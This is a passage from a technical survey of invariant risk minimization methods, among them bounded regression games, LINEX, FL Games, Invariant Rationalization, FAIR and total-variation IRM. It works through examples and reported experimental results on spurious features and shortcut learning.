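Without a bound, the sum alternates between 0.8 and 0.3 forever, while the individual coefficients grow in magnitude by 0.5 at every move. If every coefficient must lie between −2 and 2, environment 1's coefficient reaches 2 and stays there. Environment 2 then sets its coefficient to −1.7, which makes the sum 0.3, the best value for environment 2, and neither coefficient changes after that. A bound of 5 would take longer to reach and would give coefficients of 5 and −4.7, with the same sum.

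Now suppose the best values are 0.8 and −0.3. The coefficients end at 2 and −2, so the sum is 0. Environment 1 would have a lower risk at a higher sum and environment 2 at a lower one, but both coefficients are already at their bounds.

So far, each environment has played an exact best response. If each instead takes one small gradient step per turn, the swing disappears. Each step moves the sum down the slope of that environment's own risk, so over a pair of turns the sum follows the slope of the total risk and settles at the ERM solution, which is 0.55 here if the feature has the same variance in both environments. The individual coefficients still drift apart, because the two gradients cancel at 0.55 without being zero. With a bound, environment 1's coefficient stops at 2, after which only environment 2's coefficient moves and the sum falls from 0.55 to 0.3. The bound therefore determines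 the outcome with either kind of update, but with small steps the training has to last long enough to reach it.

### The bounded regression game

In *Linear Regression Games* (October 2020), Ahuja and colleagues turned this behaviour into a method for any number of features. The representation is the identity, and every coefficient of every classifier must lie between $-W$ and $W$. Let $w^*_{1i}$ and $w^*_{2i}$ be the least-squares coefficients on feature $i$ in the two environments. The ensemble's coefficient at equilibrium is

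$$\bar w_i = \begin{cases} w^*_{1i} & \text{if the signs agree and } |w^*_{1i}| \le |w^*_{2i}|, \\ w^*_{2i} & \text{if the signs agree and } |w^*_{2i}| < |w^*_{1i}|, \\ 0 & \text{if the signs are opposite.} \end{cases}$$

In other words, the game takes the interval between the two environments' best values and picks the point nearest to zero.

The formula requires $W$ to be large enough to allow both least-squares solutions, and it still requires that no feature is a linear combination of the others. Its most demanding assumption is that any feature whose best coefficient varies between the environments is uncorrelated with every other feature. This splits the risk into separate terms, so each varying feature has its own one-coefficient game. These games stay independent when the bound limits each coefficient separately, but a limit on the overall length of the coefficient vector would make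 each coefficient's allowed range depend on the others.

To prove this for a single coefficient, let $a$ and $b$ be the best values for environments 1 and 2, with $b < a$. At equilibrium the sum cannot lie above $a$, because both environments would then reduce their coefficients, or below $b$, because both would increase them. If the sum lies strictly between $b$ and $a$, environment 1 must be at $W$ and environment 2 at $-W$, or one of them would move. The sum is then 0, which is possible only if $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs. If both are positive, the sum must therefore equal $a$ or $b$. It cannot equal $a$, because environment 2 would then be at $-W$ and environment 1's coefficient would have to be $a + W$, which is over the limit. The sum therefore equals $b$, the smaller value.

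Under the same assumptions, Ahuja and colleagues prove that alternating best responses reach this equilibrium from any starting point. Each turn is an ordinary least-squares problem with bounded coefficients, which is convex and easy to solve. They give a limit of $2W/\Delta_{\min}$ turns, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero difference between the environments' best coefficients on any feature. In the first example this limit is $4/0.5 = 8$, and the table shows each environment moving four times. The limit makes sense only as a rough count of turns per environment, because with best values of 0.8 and −0.3 it comes to 3.6, while the two environments make five moves between them. If the environments nearly agree on a feature, $\Delta_{\min}$ is small and the worst case takes many turns.

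Ahuja and colleagues compare the game with ERM in the model where hidden variables influence both the label and the spurious features. They assume that the hidden variables enter the spurious features through an orthogonal matrix, which makes those features uncorrelated. They prove that the game's coefficients are then closer than ERM's to the ideal ones, which are the true coefficients on the causes and zero on everything else. This holds for any proportion of data from the two environments, apart from isolated exceptions. The game's coefficients are closer because ERM's coefficient on a spurious feature is a weighted average of the best values for the two environments, while the game's is the point between those values nearest to zero. If the environments have equal weight and the feature has equal variance in both, best values of 0.5 and 1 give a coefficient of 0.5 for the game and 0.75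 for ERM. Best values of 0.5 and −1 give 0 for the game and −0.25 for ERM.

This was the first algorithm for the problem proven both to converge and to improve on ERM. It needs only two environments, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for IRM in the same family of models needs a number of environments that grows in proportion to the number of features. But its guarantee is weaker, because the game recovers the ideal coefficients exactly only if the best values have opposite signs on every spurious feature. Otherwise it just gets closer to them than ERM does.

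Ahuja and colleagues state that the comparison with ERM extends to more than two environments, but their own formula contradicts this. With an odd number of environments, the equilibrium coefficient is the median of the environments' best values. Suppose three environments have best values of 0.8, 0.7 and −0.3 on a spurious feature of equal variance. The game's coefficient is 0.7 and ERM's is 0.4, so ERM is closer to zero. A game between only the first and third environments would remove the feature because their best values have opposite signs, but this no longer happens when the second environment is added.

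### Why the equilibrium is usually not invariant

An ensemble coefficient of 0.3 does not satisfy the IRM constraint, because environment 1 would have a lower risk at 0.8. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge this and present the bounded game as a principled alternative to searching for invariant predictors. The game does produce an invariant predictor when the two environments' best coefficients have opposite signs on every feature where they differ. Those features all drop out, and the predictor is invariant on the remaining features because their coefficients are optimal in both environments.

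The game also cannot distinguish causes from spurious features. It shrinks the coefficient on a true cause if the cause's effect varies between the two environments, and it leaves the coefficient on a spurious feature unchanged if that coefficient is the same in both.

In the running example, the best coefficients on $(X_1, X_2)$ are (0.5, 0.5) in environment 1 and (0.8, 0.2) in environment 2. The formula does not apply here because the features are correlated. Applied to each feature separately, it would give (0.5, 0.2), whereas solving the game directly with a bound of 2 gives (0.8, 0.2). The best coefficients add up to 1 in both environments. Environment 1 raises its weight on $X_2$ to the limit, and environment 2 then sets its own weight so that the sum of the two weights equals environment 2's optimum. The resulting predictor does better than ERM when $X_2$ reverses, but it still uses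 the spurious feature, and the game has merely selected the better of the two environments' own solutions.

### Tests on simulated regressions

In 2020, Ahuja and colleagues tested the bounded game on simulated data like the data Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM. They measured the squared distance between the estimated and ideal coefficients rather than prediction error. One baseline was invariant causal prediction (ICP), an older method that uses statistical tests to find subsets of features with a stable relation to the label.

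The smallest test has the structure of the running example, except that the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in one environment and 2.0 in the other. The ideal coefficients are (1, 0).

| Method | Estimated coefficients | Squared distance from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded game, $W = 2$ | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.005 |
| Bounded game, $W = 5$ | (0.95, 0.04) | 0.005 |
| IRMv1 | (0.63, 0.44) | 0.33 |
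| ERM | (0.34, 0.67) | 0.88 |
| Unbounded game | (0.34, 0.67) | 0.88 |
| ICP | (0, 0) | 1.0 |

The unbounded game matches ERM because the implementation took small gradient steps, under which the sum settles at the ERM solution. Ahuja and colleagues also tried replacing the hard limit with a penalty on large coefficients, but this hardly helped, with errors of 0.83 and 0.87. A penalty slows the drift, but it does not hold one environment's coefficients fixed while the other's adjust.

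The bounded game's result overstates how well the method works. If $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, which reproduces the reported ERM coefficients, then the best coefficients for the low-noise environment alone are about (0.96, 0.04). The game has again converged to one environment's own solution, which is almost ideal only because the label in that environment has almost no noise. Someone who knew which environment to trust could have done just as well by running ordinary least squares on it, so the game's contribution is to select that environment without prior knowledge.

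The larger tests have five causes and five spurious features. In each test, either the label noise or the noise in the spurious features differs between environments, and hidden variables are either absent or present. The table gives average errors over ten trials with 1,000 samples.

| What varies | Hidden variables | ERM | IRMv1 | ICP | Bounded game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | No | 4.51 | 3.04 | 5.00 | 0.03 |
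| Label noise | Yes | 4.35 | 2.88 | 5.00 | 0.05 |
| Noise in spurious features | No | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| Noise in spurious features | Yes | 1.19 | 0.88 | 2.50 | 0.55 |

The game does much better than the other methods when the label noise varies, probably for the same reason as in the small test. Its lead over IRMv1 is smaller when the noise in the spurious features varies, and ICP is almost exact in one of those settings. An error of 5.00 for ICP means it accepted no features at all. The game did well even though the spurious features in these tests are effects of the label and correlate with one another, which the theory does not cover.

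With 20 samples, it had the highest error of the four methods in every setting, between 6.1 and 9.3, which was worse than setting all the coefficients to zero. It overtook ERM and IRMv1 in all four settings only at 500 samples or more. Estimated coefficients are noisier in small samples, but too little training may also have contributed. Ahuja and colleagues trained for a fixed 200 passes over the data, and each pass contains fewer steps when there is less data, so the coefficients may not have reached the bound.

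### The bounded game as a source of explanations

Shrinking a coefficient that differs between two datasets can be useful even when the goal isn't an invariant predictor. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) uses the bounded game to explain individual decisions of a black-box model. The usual method, LIME, perturbs the input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model whose coefficients serve as the explanation. These coefficients can change greatly when the perturbations are redrawn or the input changes slightly.

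Their method, LINEX, resamples the perturbed inputs to create two or more environments and then plays the bounded game between them. It adds an extra limit on the sum of the absolute coefficients to keep the explanation short. When this limit is loose, the equilibrium follows the same formula as before. A feature whose effect changes sign gets a coefficient of zero, and any other feature gets the smaller of its two estimates. Independent Gaussian perturbations produce independent features, so the troublesome assumption about correlation is easy to satisfy here.

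Dhurandhar and colleagues compared LINEX with other explanation methods on five datasets of tables, images and text. It was significantly better in 21 of 40 comparisons and worse in 5. The gains were mainly in stability. On the Iris flower data, the average difference between the explanations of neighbouring examples was 0.044 with LINEX and 0.319 with LIME. The more stable explanations were sometimes less accurate. On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, LINEX's average error in reproducing the model's output was 0.100, compared with 0.001 for a rival method. The two environments in these experiments are resamples of one set of points, so they differ only by chance. The game therefore filters out sampling noise here, and its success is not evidence that it can handle real differences between environments.

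### Best-response training for neural networks

None of the convergence results apply to the networks in Ahuja and colleagues' original experiments, which came before the regression game and had no bound. Those experiments used two versions of the algorithm.

With a *fixed representation*, each environment has its own network, which takes raw pixels as input and has two hidden layers of 390 units. Environment 1 takes a gradient step on its own network to reduce the ensemble's loss on a batch of its own data, then environment 2 does the same, and the cycle repeats. A single gradient step is a very rough approximation to a best response, which would require training the network to convergence at every turn.

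With a *learned representation*, the environments' networks share a further network $\Phi$ beneath them. After each environment has taken its step, $\Phi$ takes a step to reduce the total risk over all environments. This step treats the classifiers as constants, although in the two-level problem the equilibrium classifiers depend on $\Phi$. The full derivative has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{d\Phi}\sum_e R_e(w^{av}\circ\Phi) \;=\; \sum_e \frac{\partial R_e}{\partial \Phi} \;+\; \sum_e \frac{\partial R_e}{\partial w^{av}}\,\frac{d w^{av}}{d\Phi}.$$

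The algorithm uses the first part and drops the second, which describes how the classifiers would respond to a change in the representation. Dropping the second part has no effect at an exact invariant predictor. The classifier is optimal in every environment there, so $\partial R_e/\partial w^{av}$ is zero and the second part vanishes. But the first part is the gradient ERM would use, and it contains no information about whether a single classifier could be optimal in every environment.

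In the running example, suppose training has found the right representation, $(X_1, cX_2)$ with $c = 0$, and the average classifier is $(1, b)$. Because $c = 0$, $b$ has no effect on the predictions and can take any value. The derivative of each environment's risk with respect to $c$ is $-2b$, so unless $b$ is exactly zero, the next step on $\Phi$ gives $c$ the same sign as $b$. The product $bc$ becomes positive, and the algorithm leaves the invariant solution because using the spurious feature lowers the training risk.

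### The oscillation and the stopping rule

During training, the ensemble's accuracy rises at first and then begins to oscillate. Ahuja and colleagues describe this for the fixed representation on Colored Fashion MNIST, where the task is to distinguish clothing from footwear and the label noise and colour probabilities are the same as in Colored MNIST. The training accuracy alternates between about 88%, when the ensemble's output is strongly correlated with colour, and about 75%, when the correlation is close to zero.

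Their explanation is that the two networks alternately reduce and increase the ensemble's reliance on colour. When the ensemble relies heavily on colour, its remaining errors are mostly on images whose colour is misleading. Environment 1 has more of these images, so on its turn, its network learns to reduce that reliance. The ensemble then makes errors on images where colour would have helped. Environment 2 has more of those, so its network learns to increase the reliance again. Over time the two networks acquire opposite correlations with colour, much as the two coefficients in the regression example grow in opposite directions.

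The regression example would suggest that training swings between the two environments' best predictors, both of which use colour. In terms of log-odds, the best predictor in environment 1 gives colour a weight of $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, and the best predictor in environment 2 gives it $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$. Both give shape a weight of $\log(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.10$. Colour outweighs shape in both, so the predicted label follows colour whenever the two conflict, and either predictor would score 10% at test time. A bound would not change this, because both weights on colour are positive and the bounded game with linear classifiers on these two features would therefore settle on environment 1's solution.

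The low-accuracy state, in which the ensemble ignores colour, is therefore neither an equilibrium nor an exact best response. Most likely, environment 1's steps overshoot, pushing against colour past the point where that environment's risk is lowest. The optimizer's details probably matter a good deal. With linear classifiers and plain gradient descent, taking one step per turn on the raw input would be the same as ERM on batches that alternate between the environments. The experiments differ from this case because each network has its own weights and Adam rescales each network's gradients separately.

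Ahuja and colleagues stop training in the low-accuracy state. They first train for as many steps as one pass over the data takes, so that the oscillation can stabilize, and then stop as soon as the training accuracy drops below a threshold chosen by looking at the accuracy plot. They show in one case that the oscillation persists when training runs much longer, so the low-accuracy state recurs and the rule does not depend on stopping at one particular time.

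Much of the result nevertheless depends on the stopping rule. Stopping half a cycle later would return a model that relies heavily on colour. The rule also treats low training accuracy as a sign that the model has abandoned the shortcut. This requires knowing that the shortcut is more accurate in training than the stable feature, and the training data do not contain that information. Colored MNIST is constructed so that the shortcut is more accurate. In the two-bit version of Kamath and colleagues, however, shape predicts the label with 90% accuracy and colour with only 75% to 80%, so a drop in training accuracy could just as well mean that the model had abandoned shape. The published tables give accuracy only at the chosen stopping point and include no ERM model stopped by a similar rule, so the game's contribution cannot be separated from the rule's.

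### Results on coloured images

The 2020 experiments covered four datasets, with ten runs of each method. The task in Colored Desprites is to classify a shape as a circle or a square. Structured Noise Fashion MNIST replaces colour with a small patch of noise whose location predicts the label. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, and the last column is for ERM trained on images without the shortcut.

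| Dataset | ERM | Game, fixed representation | Game, learned representation | IRMv1 | ERM without shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10.5 ± 0.7 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 49.1 ± 3.4 | 62.8 ± 9.6 | 71.4 ± 0.7 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 22.5 ± 0.7 | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 55.3 ± 12.4 | 74.7 ± 0.5 |
| Colored Desprites | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 51.8 ± 6.0 | 67.0 ± 0.7 |
| Structured Noise Fashion MNIST | 20.1 ± 8.1 | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 61.5 ± 0.5 | 63.9 ± 11.0 | 74.7 ± 0.5 |

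The game was far better than ERM on all four datasets. It was clearly better than IRMv1 on Colored Fashion MNIST and slightly worse on the other three, where the differences were well within IRMv1's large variation between runs. The game's results varied much less. Some of this consistency may come from the stopping rule, since runs that stop at a similar training accuracy are likely to resemble one another.

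Several scores are less impressive than the comparison with ERM suggests. The two classes are roughly equal in size, so random guessing would score about 50%. The game scored only about 50% on Colored Desprites, as did the learned representation on Colored MNIST. Learning the representation, which is essential according to the theory of IRM, lowered accuracy by 11 points on Colored MNIST and made little difference elsewhere.

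The training accuracies show another problem. A predictor that ignores the shortcut should be about equally accurate in training and at test time, but on Structured Noise Fashion MNIST the game with a learned representation scored 47.7% in training and 61.5% at test time. It had learned to predict *against* the patch, which raises test accuracy because the test environment reverses the relation between patch and label. A predictor's accuracy changes linearly with the share of images whose patch agrees with the label, so interpolating between the two scores gives an accuracy of about 54% in an environment where the patch carries no information. IRMv1 had the same flaw on this dataset, with 52.6% in training and 63.9% at test time.

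### Damping the oscillation

In *FL Games*, Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) adapted the game to federated learning, in which a server trains a shared model on data that stay with separate clients, such as hospitals or phones. Each client becomes an environment and a player. The oscillation made it hard to decide when to stop training, and taking turns made a full round longer as the number of clients grew. Gupta and colleagues found that the clients could all update at once without losing accuracy.

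To damp the oscillation, Gupta and colleagues had each client respond to both the other clients' current classifiers and the average of their last few, five in the main experiments. On Colored MNIST, this reduced the oscillations in accuracy from every step to about once every 50 rounds. They aimed to make good stopping points easier to find and did not expect to remove the oscillation altogether. They kept the rule of stopping once the training accuracy drops below a threshold.

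The memory also changes the game. In the objective as written, each client's loss includes the other clients twice, through their current and past classifiers, while the final model includes every client once. Suppose two clients both have a best coefficient of 1. The only state in which neither would change its coefficient has both at 2/3, so the final average is 2/3 instead of 1. In a classification task, this would mostly affect the model's confidence rather than the predicted labels, but it means the equivalence theorem no longer covers the method.

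The memory had little effect on accuracy. With a fixed representation and clients taking turns, it changed test accuracy from 66.6 ± 1.6% to 66.8 ± 1.8% on Colored MNIST, and from 68.4 ± 1.8% to 71.8 ± 1.6% on Colored Fashion MNIST. On a version of CIFAR-10 with a black patch as the shortcut, every variant of the game scored between 45% and 52%, which is about chance. The original game did better on Colored MNIST in these experiments than in 2020, by about 7 points with a fixed representation and 15 with a learned one, so the details of training matter more than the memory.

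Gupta and colleagues also made each client's response more exact by increasing the number of gradient steps per turn from one up to a full pass over the client's data. With a full pass, training accuracy stopped oscillating and converged, but test accuracy fell as the number of steps increased. This suggests that the game doesn't work because its players approach an equilibrium, since more exact responses should then have helped. The decline is expected from the log-odds above, because the best response in each environment relies on colour.

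## Enforcing the constraint with an adversary

In the game of Ahuja and colleagues, each environment has its own classifier, and the predictor is their average. An adversarial method also trains one classifier per environment, but only to test the predictor, which uses a single shared classifier. Each environment's rival classifier is trained on the same features to achieve a lower risk there than the shared one. If no rival can, the shared classifier is optimal in every environment, as the IRM constraint requires.

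### The optimality gap

The *optimality gap* of a classifier $w$ in environment $e$ is its risk there minus the lowest risk attainable on the same representation:

$$G_e(w, \Phi) = R_e(w \circ \Phi) - \min_{v} R_e(v \circ \Phi).$$

The gap cannot be negative, because $w$ is one of the permitted classifiers. It is zero exactly when $w$ solves the lower-level problem of environment $e$, so the IRM constraint holds exactly when the gap is zero in every environment. Penalizing the sum of the gaps therefore restates the constraint and, unlike IRMv1, does not fix the classifier in advance. As in the averaging game, the choice of permitted classifiers determines how strict the constraint is.

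In the running example, ERM's risks are 0.59 and 0.84 and the lowest attainable risks are 0.50 and 0.80, so its gaps are about 0.09 and 0.04. For each choice of features, the table gives the gaps of the shared classifier with the lowest total risk.

| Features kept | Best shared classifier | Total risk | Gap in environment 1 | Gap in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | predict 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
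| $X_1$ | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 0.44 | 2.22 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | (0.71, 0.29) | 1.43 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The gap depends on the representation as well as the predictions. If the representation keeps both features, the coefficients (1, 0) have gaps of 0.50 and 0.20, because the rivals can use $X_2$ even though the shared classifier gives it zero weight.

### The adversarial objective

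Subtracting a minimum is the same as adding a maximum, which turns the penalized problem into a contest:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \max_{v_1,\dots,v_m}\ \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \sum_e \big[R_e(w \circ \Phi) - R_e(v_e \circ \Phi)\big].$$

Training alternates between improving the rivals $v_e$ and improving the shared predictor. The objective falls when the representation keeps features that help the shared classifier and drops those that mainly help the rivals.

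For a fixed representation, the rivals' risks do not depend on $w$, so the best shared classifier is the ERM classifier for any $\lambda$. The adversary can only affect the choice of representation. In the example, the objective is $1.43 + 0.13\lambda$ with both features and 2 with $X_1$ alone, so the solution switches from exactly ERM to exactly the invariant predictor at $\lambda \approx 4.4$. IRMv1 instead shrinks the coefficient on $X_2$ gradually and never quite removes it.

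This switch requires a representation that either keeps a feature or drops it. With the representation $(X_1, cX_2)$, the discontinuity of the exact problem returns, and once the classifiers are fully trained, no gradient moves $c$ towards 0. The two main adversarial methods avoid this problem by selecting features with masks.

### Invariant Rationalization

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, used the gap to explain text classifiers. A *rationale* is a short selection of words that is sufficient for predicting the label. Their method trains three networks. A generator selects the rationale $Z$, a shared predictor sees only $Z$, and an environment-aware predictor sees $Z$ and the environment's label $E$, so it can act as a different classifier in each environment. If $L_s$ and $L_a$ are the losses of the shared and environment-aware predictors, the generator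 minimizes

$$L_s + \lambda\, h(L_s - L_a),$$

where $h$ is an increasing function such as $h(t) = t$, or one that replaces negative values with zero. With cross-entropy and sufficiently flexible predictors, the two losses are equal exactly when the environment gives no information about the label beyond what the rationale provides.

Chang and colleagues illustrate this with three binary features that each predict the label with 90% accuracy. $X_1$ is a cause of the label, $X_2$ is an effect of it, and $X_3$ depends on the other two. In a second environment, the share of examples with $X_1 = 1$ rises from 50% to 60% and nothing else changes. The label is still 1 in 90% of cases with $X_1 = 1$, but it is now 1 in 92.6% of cases with $X_2 = 1$, so $X_2$ alone is not invariant.

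The example shows less than it seems to, because the pair $(X_1, X_2)$ is still invariant. Once $X_1$ is known, the shift has no further effect on the label. The pair also has a lower cross-entropy than $X_1$ alone (0.18 against 0.33), so the method would select the pair unless the rationale were limited to one feature. To rule out the pair, the relation between the label and $X_2$ itself would have to change.

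In their main test, Chang and colleagues planted a comma or full stop in film reviews. The mark matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other, and only 10% or 30% at test time. A standard method that ignores environments selected the planted mark in 78.2% of test reviews and reached 72.3% accuracy. Invariant Rationalization never selected it and reached 87.1%. But Chang and colleagues used validation reviews in which the mark carried no information about the label to choose $\lambda$ and the length of training, and someone facing an unknown shortcut would not have such data.

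They also tested the method on beer reviews, where ratings for appearance, aroma and palate are strongly correlated. The two environments differed in the strength of that correlation. For 20-word appearance rationales measured against human annotations, the method's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 53.5, compared with 14.5 for the better of two baselines. It had the best F1 score in eight of nine combinations of aspect and rationale length. Validation accuracy differed much less, so the benefit was mainly in selecting words that matched the annotations.

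*Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains* (2020) uses a related measure for data such as molecules grouped by chemical scaffold. It compares a classifier trained on all the other environments with one trained on the environment in question. On both features of the running example, the differences would be 0.18 and 0.45, a stronger signal than the ordinary gaps of 0.09 and 0.04.

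### Adversarial invariance estimation

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, supplied the statistical guarantee that Invariant Rationalization lacked. Their estimator, FAIR, has a predictor $g$ and one adversary $f_e$ per environment:

$$\min_g \max_{f_e}\ \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e[\ell(Y, g(X))] + \gamma \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - g(X))\,f_e(X) - \tfrac{1}{2} f_e(X)^2\big].$$

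The second term is the optimality gap for half the squared error. To see this, let the rival be $g + f_e$, so that the adversary learns a correction to the shared predictor:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(Y - g)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(Y - g - f_e)^2 = (Y - g)f_e - \tfrac{1}{2}f_e^2.$$

For the ERM predictor in environment 1, the best correction is $(-0.21, +0.21)$, which changes the coefficients to (0.5, 0.5).

Each adversary may use only the variables that $g$ uses. Without this restriction, the adversaries could always use $X_2$, and the invariant predictor (1, 0) would incur a penalty. Gu and colleagues point out that the penalty would then have the same effect as ordinary least squares.

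Their guarantee assumes that some set of variables $S^*$ gives the same expected label in every environment. It also assumes that the environments expose every harmful alternative. If adding a set of variables $S$ to $S^*$ would bias the pooled regression, then the expected label given $S$ must differ between at least two environments. Two environments can be enough. The weight $\gamma$ must be at least eight times the largest value, over all harmful sets, of

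$$\frac{\text{squared bias from adding the set to } S^*}{\text{average gap of the pooled regression on the set}}.$$

In the running example, this ratio is 4.4 for both features together and 2.6 for $X_2$ alone. The theorem therefore requires a weight of about 36, although 4.4 is enough when the distributions are known exactly. With enough data, the estimator then keeps all of $S^*$, drops every harmful variable, and estimates the invariant function about as accurately as a regression that was given $S^*$.

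The guarantee covers representations that select variables. For learned linear representations, Gu and colleagues state that there must be at least as many environments as the representation has dimensions. They conjecture that there may be no finite number that suffices for more flexible representations.

The guarantee also applies to the solution of the min–max problem, which gradient training may not find. The search over subsets is still combinatorial, and the same lead authors later proved the NP-hardness result for the linear case. In practice, FAIR multiplies each feature by a random gate, usually close to 0 or 1, and learns how likely each gate is to be open. The classifiers could cancel a constant gate of 0.3 by rescaling, since it would be another value of $c$, but they cannot cancel a gate that keeps changing.

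The 2024 experiments all used two training environments. In a linear simulation with 70 variables, the squared error of pooled least squares stayed near 1.5 regardless of the amount of data, while FAIR's fell to about 0.01 with 1,000 examples per environment. With 5,000 examples per environment, refitting a regression on the variables FAIR selected brought the error close to that of a regression on the true causes. In a smaller simulation with 15 variables, only FAIR and a closely related estimator converged to the right coefficients. IRM barely improved on least squares, even though Gu and colleagues used the true coefficients to choose its penalty weight.

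They also used measurements from a real optical device in which the physical causes of a sensor's reading are known. With neural networks, FAIR recovered the five causes: three light intensities and two polarizer angles. The linear version missed the angles because their effect is nonlinear. After refitting, FAIR explained about 91% of the variance in all five test settings. The variance explained by a network trained on the pooled data fell by about 20 percentage points when the experimenters manipulated the spurious sensor.

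The last test was to tell water birds from land birds using 500 features from a pretrained image network. The background matched the bird in 90–95% of images in one training environment, 70–75% in the other and 2% at test time. FAIR performed about as well as a linear model trained on data with no link between bird and background. IRM did worse than a regression trained on the second environment alone.

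### Undertrained adversaries and finite weights

If the rivals are undertrained, the measured gap is too small. If every rival starts as a copy of the shared classifier and is not trained further, the measured gap is zero for every representation and the method is ERM. In the running example, when the rivals have moved a tenth of the way from the ERM classifier to their own best classifiers, the measured gap is only 19% of the true gap. The weight needed to remove $X_2$ then rises from 4.4 to about 23.

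The measured gap can be negative if a rival does worse than the shared classifier. With $h(t) = t$, the generator in Invariant Rationalization would then lower its loss by choosing words on which its environment-aware predictor performs poorly, whether or not they are invariant. Replacing negative values with zero removes this incentive, but then there is no penalty unless the rival outperforms the shared classifier. The gap to be detected can also be tiny. In Chang and colleagues' three-feature example, the gap for $X_2$ alone is about 0.001, compared with a cross-entropy of about 0.3.

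Gu and colleagues describe their training as "highly non-stable". In their simulations with neural networks, the gates for some effects of the label at first opened about as fast as those for its causes, and this trend reversed only midway through training. Stopping early could therefore have left spurious features in the model. Their theory also covers inexact solutions. Until the total error is small compared with the signals in the data, the bound on the harm from poor optimization grows in proportion to $1 + \gamma$, so a larger $\gamma$ makes accurate training more important.

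Any finite weight fails if the environments are similar enough. If $\zeta$ had variance 1.1 in environment 2 instead of 4, the two gaps on both features would total 0.0006, and the weight would have to exceed 1,680 to remove $X_2$, so a weight of 36 would return the ERM solution. Nobody can calculate the required weight in advance, because it depends on the invariant predictor the method is meant to find.

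An extremely large weight is also unsafe. With 1,000 examples per environment, each rival fits some of the noise in its own data, which gives even $X_1$ a total gap of about 0.001 on average. At a weight of 36, this adds a negligible 0.04 to the objective. At weights above about 2,000, using no features at all would give a lower objective on average.

### An adversary that sets the weight

A second kind of adversary adjusts the weight on the measure of violation, not the measure itself. The idea comes from Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*. The total variation of a function is the integral of the size of its gradient, and image-restoration methods minimize it to remove noise while preserving sharp edges. Lai and Wang interpret IRMv1's penalty as a squared version of the total variation of the risk as a function of the classifier. Their interpretation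 assumes that the environment affects the risk only through the classifier. This is hard to justify before training has found an invariant representation, since in the running example the environment changes the risk through the noise in $X_2$.

IRMv1 averages the squared gradients over the environments. Lai and Wang instead square the average size of the gradients:

$$\min_\Phi\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_e R_e + \lambda\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_e \big|\nabla_w R_e\big|\Big)^2.$$

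For gradients of 0.4 and 0, IRMv1's penalty is 0.08 and Lai and Wang's is 0.04. Both penalties are zero only if every gradient is zero, so with the same scalar classifier and a large $\lambda$, they allow the same solutions, including the two-bit Colored MNIST solution that relies on colour. Lai and Wang also acknowledge that for a neural network, the gradient may be zero at a maximum of the risk.

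They prove that a fixed $\lambda$ cannot in general make this objective equal to the worst risk over all possible environments, but that a weight $\lambda_\Phi$ that varies with the representation can. However, $\lambda_\Phi$ is essentially whatever number makes up the difference between the average risk and the worst risk, so calculating it would require knowing the worst risk, including in unobserved environments.

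*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) introduced OOD-TV-IRM, a method that learns the penalty weight. A second network with parameters $\Psi$ takes the parameters of $\Phi$ as input and outputs the weight $\lambda(\Psi, \Phi)$. Training adjusts $\Phi$ to lower the objective and $\Psi$ to raise the penalty. This is a primal-dual method, with $\Phi$ as the primal variable and $\Psi$ as the dual.

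Wang and colleagues call the target a *semi-Nash equilibrium*. As in a Nash equilibrium, $\Psi$ is the best response to $\Phi$, but $\Phi$ only has to be the best choice when $\Psi$ responds anew to each alternative. This is nearly the definition of a solution to a min–max problem, so their theorem that every solution is a semi-Nash equilibrium adds little.

The inner maximization also has a simple solution. The squared gradient term is never negative, so whenever it is positive, the best response is to make the weight as large as possible. Only a bound on the parameters limits the weight, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the largest number a computer can represent provides one. An exact solution would therefore be close to IRMv1 with an enormous weight. It would enforce a zero gradient, which is a weaker condition than a zero optimality gap, and the learned weight has no necessary relation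 to the $\lambda_\Phi$ of the earlier theorem.

Their convergence theorem does not show that training reaches a solution. It requires step $k$ to have length at most $1/k^p$ with $p > 1$, so the parameters travel a finite total distance whatever the objective. With $p = 2$, neither set of parameters can move more than about 1.64 from its starting point.

The table compares results from the two papers on two real datasets. The tasks are to recognize smiles in photographs from CelebA, where smiling is correlated with gender, and to predict the prices of houses built after 1950 from those built earlier. The figures are for the worst test environment.

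| Study | Method | CelebA accuracy | House-price squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Wang | ERM | 46.4% | 0.63 |
| Lai and Wang | IRMv1 | 74.1% | 1.03 |
| Lai and Wang | Total variation | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| Wang and colleagues | IRMv1 | 74.1% | 0.64 |
| Wang and colleagues | Total variation | 74.6% | 0.56 |
| Wang and colleagues | IRMv1, learned weight | 75.5% | 0.48 |
| Wang and colleagues | Total variation, learned weight | 75.6% | 0.48 |

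Learning the weight improved on the corresponding fixed-weight method on all seven of Wang and colleagues' datasets. On CelebA, the gain was 1.0 to 1.4 points, less than the standard deviation of about 2 points between runs. The improvement on house prices was larger. Wang and colleagues did not test ERM, and the earlier ERM result on house prices would be an unreliable substitute because IRMv1's error there differs so much between the papers. Their Colored MNIST dataset is a ten-digit task with coloured backgrounds and is unrelated to the colour-reversal test.

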